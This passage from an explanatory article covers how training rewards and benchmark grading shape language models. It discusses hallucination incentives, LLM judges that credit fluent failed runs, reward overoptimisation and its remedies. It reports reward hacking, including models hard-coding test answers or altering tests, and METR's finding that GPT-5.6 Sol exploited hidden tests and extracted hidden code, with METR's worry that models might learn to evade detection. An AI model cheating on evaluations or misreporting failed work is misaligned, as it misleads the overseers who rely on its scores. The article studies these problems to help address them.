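| 1934 | 0 | −0.5 | 20% | 18% |
| 1937 | 0 | −0.5 | 20% | 18% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.5 | 20% | 18% |

A real model has no such list of whole responses. The program applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so bad reasoning that precedes a correct answer becomes more likely along with the answer.

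If all five responses had scored the same, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Because the mean is calculated separately for each prompt, a response's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. A response that scores 0.6 becomes less likely if the others scored 0.9, and one that scores 0.2 becomes more likely if the others scored 0.1.

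### Marking schemes that reward guessing

In the library example, "I don't know" scores as badly as a made-up year. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this marking helps explain why language models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods. They asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

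Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that is 25 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.25 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such marking, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must have a chance above zero of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Their remedy is an old one from school examinations. The question states a confidence target t, and the marking works as follows:

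correct = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong = −t / (1 − t)

A guess that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. The guess at 25 per cent confidence now earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 on average.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
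|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the penalty of 3, the scores in the library example become 1, −3, −3, −3 and 0. The advantages are about +1.5 for 1931, −0.8 for each wrong year and +0.9 for "I don't know". With the same step size, the probability of "I don't know" rises from 20 to 24 per cent, whereas it fell to 18 per cent under right-or-wrong marking.

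Both schemes also teach the model that the answer is 1931, which won't help it with questions about other obscure libraries. But the tendency to name a year at all might carry over to those questions. The four responses that named a year had an average advantage of +0.13 under right-or-wrong marking and −0.23 under the penalty.

When a test score is the reward, the marking scheme directly affects the model's weights. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores. They also trace the origin of hallucination to pre-training. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. They argue that later training hasn't removed the problem because of how tests are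 marked.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten influential benchmarks mark answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a fabrication. The paper contrasts guessing with a model's habit of opening with "Certainly". One extra test can correct that habit because dropping the word hardly affects any other score, whereas a model that stops guessing loses marks on most of the tests its developer reports.

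*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores with and without this check, first with no marking scheme in the question and then with one equivalent to losing 1 point for an error.

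| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with stated scheme, no check | Score with stated scheme, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A team would keep the check if it tracked the penalised score but drop it if it tracked accuracy, which supports the claim about developers' incentives. But the experiment didn't train any models, so it can't show that training with penalised marking would reduce hallucination in ordinary use. Telling the models the stakes was not enough to make them careful. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

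### Objections, and what benchmarks have done since

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to follow the threshold stated in a test and still bluff in conversation. Without a stated threshold, somebody has to decide how bad an error is, and this varies a great deal. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A high threshold can also withhold answers that users want. At t = 0.9, a model that is 85 per cent sure should not answer, though many users would prefer that it did.

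Real answers also fit poorly into the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". "Probably the early 1930s" is useful but belongs in none of them, and a biography may contain forty claims, two of them false. When a language model marks the answers, it sometimes accepts a bluff as correct, so the penalty misses the errors that are hardest to spot. Benchmarks are also only one source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models learn annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. New marking schemes for benchmarks would not change that preference.

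Some evaluations now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduces a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cites Kalai and his co-authors and scores wrong answers below abstentions. The benchmark launched with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure.

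The company's main ranking is more of a compromise. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this benchmark counts for 15 per cent of it, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. Another test, HLE-Diamond, still uses pass-or-fail marking and counts for 10. Most of the remaining weight goes to coding, science and office work, according to the writer Sebastian Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0 of the index.

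The hallucination rate counts for only 5 per cent of the index, but that is enough to discourage wild guesses on this test. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. A model that knows half of 1,000 answers and declines the rest earns 5 index points for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating. If it now guesses on 100 of the questions it had declined, at 25 per cent confidence, it gains 0.25 points for accuracy and loses 0.79 for hallucination. At 60 per cent confidence, it would gain 0.60 and lose 0.45. By contrast, on HLE-Diamond, a hundred guesses in a thousand at 25 per cent confidence would still add 0.25 points.

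Models have differed widely on this measure, and more knowledgeable models have not always guessed less. The news site The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro had greater factual coverage than its predecessor but the same hallucination rate, 88 per cent. In an April 2026 copy of the results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent. In a later table from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. The fall is large, but the benchmark changed version between the two tables, and they don't show how Google trained the model, so it is unclear whether the new marking contributed.

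### Metrics and reward models as the same kind of object

A language model takes in a response and outputs a number whether it is grading a benchmark or supplying a reward. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that this makes reward models and evaluation metrics the same kind of object, and that two research communities have been studying it under different names and repeating each other's mistakes.

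The history partly supports him. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems by reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the words a text shares with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy text full of the right words. Metrics that compare meaning made this much less common, and researchers began to validate new metrics before trying them as rewards. Work on human feedback then developed separately. As Gehrmann notes, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cites none of the earlier work on training text generators by reinforcement learning and doesn't evaluate its reward model.

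To measure the separation, he collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for words such as "metric" or "reward". Less than 10 per cent of citations went from one field to the other, while reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40 per cent of the time. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, and a low citation rate doesn't by itself mean that either side missed something useful.

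Two small experiments address that doubt. One used a benchmark for reward models in which the task is to pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on the benchmark's hard cases. It has 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 for GPT-4o and 79 for Aya Expanse, the two best models on the benchmark. For Chinese into English, it chose correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 77 for GPT-4o and 76 for Aya Expanse. An old specialist metric can therefore beat a large general model on part of this task, but the benchmark's original comparison did not include one.

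In the other experiment, language models judged whether a summary was attributable to its source article, on 7,793 examples that people had already labelled. Their verdicts correlated with the human ones at between 0.42 and 0.50, while a dedicated metric, which had the advantage of training on the same dataset, reached 0.59. More worryingly, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 per cent of the examples, although the human raters agreed on only 73 per cent. Two judges may share blind spots, in which case a team that trains against one and checks the result with the other will catch fewer problems than it expects.

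Gehrmann accepts that metrics and reward models have different uses. A metric normally covers one narrow quality, such as the accuracy of a translation, and works the same way in any organisation. A reward model has to cover everything users ask for, including requests the AI should refuse, so it reflects one company's policies. A good metric is also tempting to use as a reward, but a team that trains on its best metric can no longer use it as an independent check.

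### How judges go wrong

A judge reads an account of the work, which can be excellent even when the work failed. For example, an agent may greet the customer, explain its plan and confirm the new booking even though the booking system returned an error. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge passes such runs.

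The study used a model with 7 billion parameters as both agent and judge, and compared a general-purpose rubric with one that a program had repeatedly revised to match the known outcomes of earlier runs. On τ-bench, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed runs with the general rubric and 11.5 per cent with the revised one. This is a reduction of one third, although the abstract describes it as "roughly half as often", and it amounts to only three runs. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The study provides better evidence that judges give fluent failures too much credit than that revising the rubric this way fixes the problem.

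The damage in training can be larger than these rates suggest. Suppose an agent tries to rebook a flight four times and fails each time. A database check scores all four runs 0, so the model gets no update. If a judge passes the run with the most polished sign-off, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that run gets an advantage of +1.7, which trains the model to sign off more convincingly.

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by correlating its scores with trusted ratings across many responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how this can mislead. He took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-5 score four responses to each from 0 to 100. He took the dataset's reference ratings as given.

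Across all responses, the correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. Between responses to the same prompt, it was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts (74 per cent for the judge and 81 per cent for the reference), so the overall correlation largely reflects agreement about which prompts get worse answers. When the judge had to choose the best of four responses to a prompt, it was right 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Its choices achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

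One cause is ties. The judge used only about 20 different values, and 67 per cent of the pairs it scored were tied. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, a random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly helped a good deal. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement that the judge's choices captured rose from 21 to 61 per cent. Some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which raised that share, and the gain was less consistent in a stricter test with four responses and a limited number of comparisons.

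Landesberg studied selection and did not train a model. But a group-based update subtracts each prompt's mean score, so it too depends only on how accurately the judge compares responses to the same prompt. Unlike in selection, random errors in training partly cancel over many thousands of prompts and mostly just slow it down. But errors that always favour the same feature, such as a confident tone, add up.

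### Passing the test without doing the task

Fluent prose can't raise a test score the way it can raise a judge's rating, but a model can still pass tests without solving the problem. People usually write test suites to catch honest mistakes, assuming that the programmer is trying to solve it. If the tests for a sorting function use three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one will pass. A model with access to the testing environment may also find the expected answers or alter the tests. Researchers call these behaviors reward hacking.

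Training reinforces shortcuts most strongly on hard problems. If one response in a group of eight passes by a trick and the other seven fail, the trick gets an advantage of +2.6. If four of the others had solved the problem properly, the trick and each correct solution would get only +0.8. Hidden tests and better-isolated environments close particular loopholes, but the team has to find each loophole first, and until then the rising reward looks like progress. A later section covers how learning such tricks affects the model's behaviour elsewhere.

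Cheating also spoils evaluations, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

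METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup, although it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

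It then had to decide how to count those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the tester drops the six, the rate is 50 per cent, based on only four tasks. A tester who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and one who counts it as success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but, in METR's case, left no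 data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

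The evaluation doesn't show whether rewards in training taught the model to cheat. A lower rate of cheating in a later model also wouldn't clearly be good news. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because penalising that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. If evaluators see much less misbehaviour in future models, METR would worry that the models had learned to evade detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

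## How far a proxy can be optimised before quality falls

A team that can't find every loophole in its grader can still limit how hard it trains a model towards a high score. It needs to measure how far the model has moved and estimate how far it can move before quality falls. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, because researchers can train one, optimise against it and compare its scores with a better standard.

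### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a single prompt it is

KL = sum over responses y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The policy in the first section gave a blunt answer with probability 0.6 and a friendly one with probability 0.4, and training shifted these to 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4), or 0.55 nats. It would be 0 if training changed nothing, and log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, if training made a one-in-a-million response certain. Researchers use KL as a distance, though it is not strictly one, because exchanging the two policies gives a different number (0.75 in the first example).

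The simplest way to spend KL is best-of-n selection. A program samples n responses from the starting model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. The weights stay the same, but the procedure as a whole acts as a new policy that favours high-scoring responses. Its divergence from the starting model is at most

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Every response the model might give can be ranked by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single drawn response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) at position u, and the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

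Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing. It is nearly exact when the model almost never writes the same response twice, which is normal for long answers.

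| Responses sampled (n) | KL, at most | Chance of outscoring a fresh response, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Reinforcement learning spends KL by changing the weights. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − λ × KL

where λ sets the price of each nat. The best policy under this objective follows the reweighting formula from the section on raters, with the training strength s equal to 1/λ. In practice, the program takes the penalty off each response's reward. If the friendly answer has reward 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 × log(0.9/0.4) and the answer earns 0.82.

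Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n. Each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that best-of-n reached 8.4 nats with 12,500 samples per prompt, while some reinforcement learning runs passed 150, though it calculates the two figures differently. The same divergence can also correspond to very different changes in reward and behaviour. A model that learns to use more semicolons moves away from its starting point without necessarily gaining any reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

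### The founding experiment

Finding where optimisation stops helping requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and people are too expensive to rate them all. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

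The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues give an example that uses the smallest language model in the study, a proxy of 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Best answer according to the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
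| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten tries, the proxy finds the right answer. With a hundred, the model has written something worse that the proxy scores higher. A single riddle gives an uneven pattern, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward relative to the starting model is

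best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b is how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the other curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Invented constants illustrate how the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ in shape. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, with a gold reward of 1.25. At 60,000 samples the reward is still 1.16, because each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.15, reinforcement learning peaks at about 106 nats with a reward of 1.55 and falls back to zero at about 790. Nothing in the procedure slows this decline, so a team that lets the run continue can lose all of its gains.

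The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

In the first section's worked example with normal errors, choosing by a noisy score always improved quality, though by less than the score indicated. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and conclude that simple independent noise can't explain the fall in their curves. They expect that most of the fall comes from responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

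Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size, so the height of the peak was predictable. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This goes against the worry that a more capable model will exploit a given grader sooner, though the comparison covers only two models, both weak by current standards.

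### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is itself a reward model, and its scores can differ from people's judgments. In the riddle example, it scores the pothole above the sponge, which most people would not. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from, but it can't detect where those labels differ from what people want. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, while human raters disagree. It had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared some of its errors, and the experiment would then understate the problem.

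Coste and colleagues made the labels less consistent by flipping a quarter of them at random. They used open models, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and again found that the gold score rose and then fell.

The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. Correcting for length, one of the best-known false signs of quality, didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

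Questions with known answers are the best way to address doubts about synthetic gold. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, used an open reward model to select one, and checked whether it was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. By the formula, 512 samples correspond to only 5.2 nats, so a badly matched reward model can do serious damage close to the starting policy.

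*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses. But whether true reward falls depends on the proxy's errors, and it never falls when those errors are independent and normally distributed.

### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large universe of possible responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of those responses relevant. A team collects M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats. Its average gain in true reward over the starting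 policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Ignoring constants, the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K). This limit holds however the comparisons are used, even without a reward model.

The first half of the proof shows that raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

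The second half concerns the data. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of them are relevant to the current prompt. The team knows nothing about the rest, so picking one of those gives an average reward. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response they mention, the best the team could do is pick the one with the highest reward. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average response when all the known ones are worse than average.

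For p = 0.01, which is an arbitrary choice, the ceiling rises slowly.

| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations | KL at which the data become the limit | Equivalent n for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 54,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 540,000 |

Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from about 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations. By paying for 900,000 more comparisons, the team gains at most 0.6 of a standard deviation, and it has to allow 2.3 more nats of divergence to get that gain. Changing p raises or lowers all the ceilings in the column but hardly changes the differences between them.

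To show that a team can get near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a full ranking. With 100,000 comparisons, this covers 447 responses. The gain from this method comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling only for enormous datasets. At M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, their formula gives a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations, less than half the ceiling of 3.9.

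Their experiment follows Gao's design with newer models. The gold standard is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them off, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then used each proxy to select the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

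For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M, the predicted form, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M. But a line in plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a statistical test found no significant difference between it and the predicted form, because the two have almost the same shape over this range, where log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6. In the noise-free tests with larger proxies, √log M did fit better. When the researchers drew the labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed a third of them, the fit fell to around 95 or 96 per cent, and plain log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy. The evidence that returns to data diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root.

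The theory predicts the height of the peak but does not explain the fall after it. Its ideal proxy gives each response the expected true reward given the data, and a policy that maximises this can't become worse on average as its budget grows. Real proxies fall short of this ideal and can score unusual text far too high. The gold rewards weren't exactly normally distributed either, and the researchers haven't tested the law on human preferences or on a policy they trained. They reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses instead of using reinforcement learning, and reweighting can't produce a trick that none of those responses contains.

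### When a few huge errors defeat a KL penalty

So far the KL budget has limited optimisation, because a policy can't raise its reward much without increasing its KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit can fail completely if rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for any c > 0.

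Their construction picks a threshold t and makes the policy give responses with rewards above t slightly more often, with total probability c/t for some fixed c. Everything else keeps its relative probability. These responses add at least c/t × t = c to the average reward. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / q)

where q is the probability of a reward above t under the starting policy. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

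Suppose we want to raise the policy's average reward by at least 10. The table compares a heavy-tailed distribution, where a reward above t has probability 1/t³, with a standard normal distribution.

| Threshold t | How often the policy gives a response above t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 500,000 |

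In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model 9,999 times out of 10,000. Once in 10,000 it gives a response that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. This greatly raises its average measured reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero, and users get the same quality as before. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation does not improve true quality. With the normal tail, the same strategy requires a larger KL divergence as t rises, so a policy has to improve its ordinary responses instead.

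Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is safe if the reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both are light-tailed. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the true quality of the best policy increases without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

Independence is a strong condition. For example, suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the grader makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The grader is then unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so true quality ends up back at the average.

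To test which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. The larger model's results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but a policy that produced the best string 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

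If light tails are typical, the fall in Gao's curves needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality, so that text with a large positive error also tends to be bad. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those they tested.

A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed construction. The test-based rewards in the previous section run from 0 to 1, so no single response can make up for 9,999 others. But a model can still pass every test by cheating, and bounds can create errors of their own. If a trading program's reward can't go above 1 or below −1, a large loss and a ruinous one can both score −1, which gives the program no incentive to avoid the ruinous one more.

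### Testing the remedies

Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties and found that none improved the best trade-off between the gold score and how far the policy moved. The gold score depended only on that distance, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty could eliminate overoptimisation with a single reward model, but this required λ = 0.2 and noticeably lowered the final gold score.

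Stopping early uses less computing, but the proxy score can't show when to stop, because it is still rising when quality starts to fall. To decide, the team needs some trusted ratings or correct answers that training doesn't use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best optimisation strength for methods with a single number to tune, such as best-of-n.

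A KL penalty also treats all movement away from the starting model alike, including movement towards much better answers. An ensemble is meant to be more selective. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and distrust responses on which the models disagree. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of five models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose response X gets 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, while Y gets 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 4.8. The mean favours Y, by 1.4 to 1.2, but the lowest score favours X, by 1.1 to 0.4.

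| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.40 | Y |
| Lowest score | 1.10 | 0.40 | X |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.20 | −0.05 | X |

With the mean, one model's mistaken score can outweigh four sensible ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, even with a quarter of the labels flipped, but the mean did overoptimise with flipped labels. With those labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules slowed the fall in gold score, and adding a penalty of λ = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, stopped it without noticeably reducing performance.

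Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less encouraging result with real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five separate pre-training runs with five fine-tuning runs each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But for both summaries and helpful conversation, two models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models from the same pre-training run made more similar mistakes, so ensembles drawn from different pre-training runs worked better. Such ensembles are hard to build because pre-training takes much more computing than fine-tuning. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even fine-tuned ensembles need extra memory and computing,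 and argues for estimates of uncertainty that need less.

Ensembles reduced reward hacking in these experiments but did not eliminate it. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these features highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The difference from Coste's result may come from the kind of error in the labels. Labels flipped at random cause different errors in each model, which an ensemble can average out. If human raters consistently favour long answers, five models trained on their ratings will all learn to score long answers highly.

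Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a second network on typical responses to predict the output of one of the reward model's inner layers. Its predictions are good only for familiar text, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. They call this caution, and it is a form of pessimism, the general policy of assuming the worst about uncertain rewards.

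| How the program chooses | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
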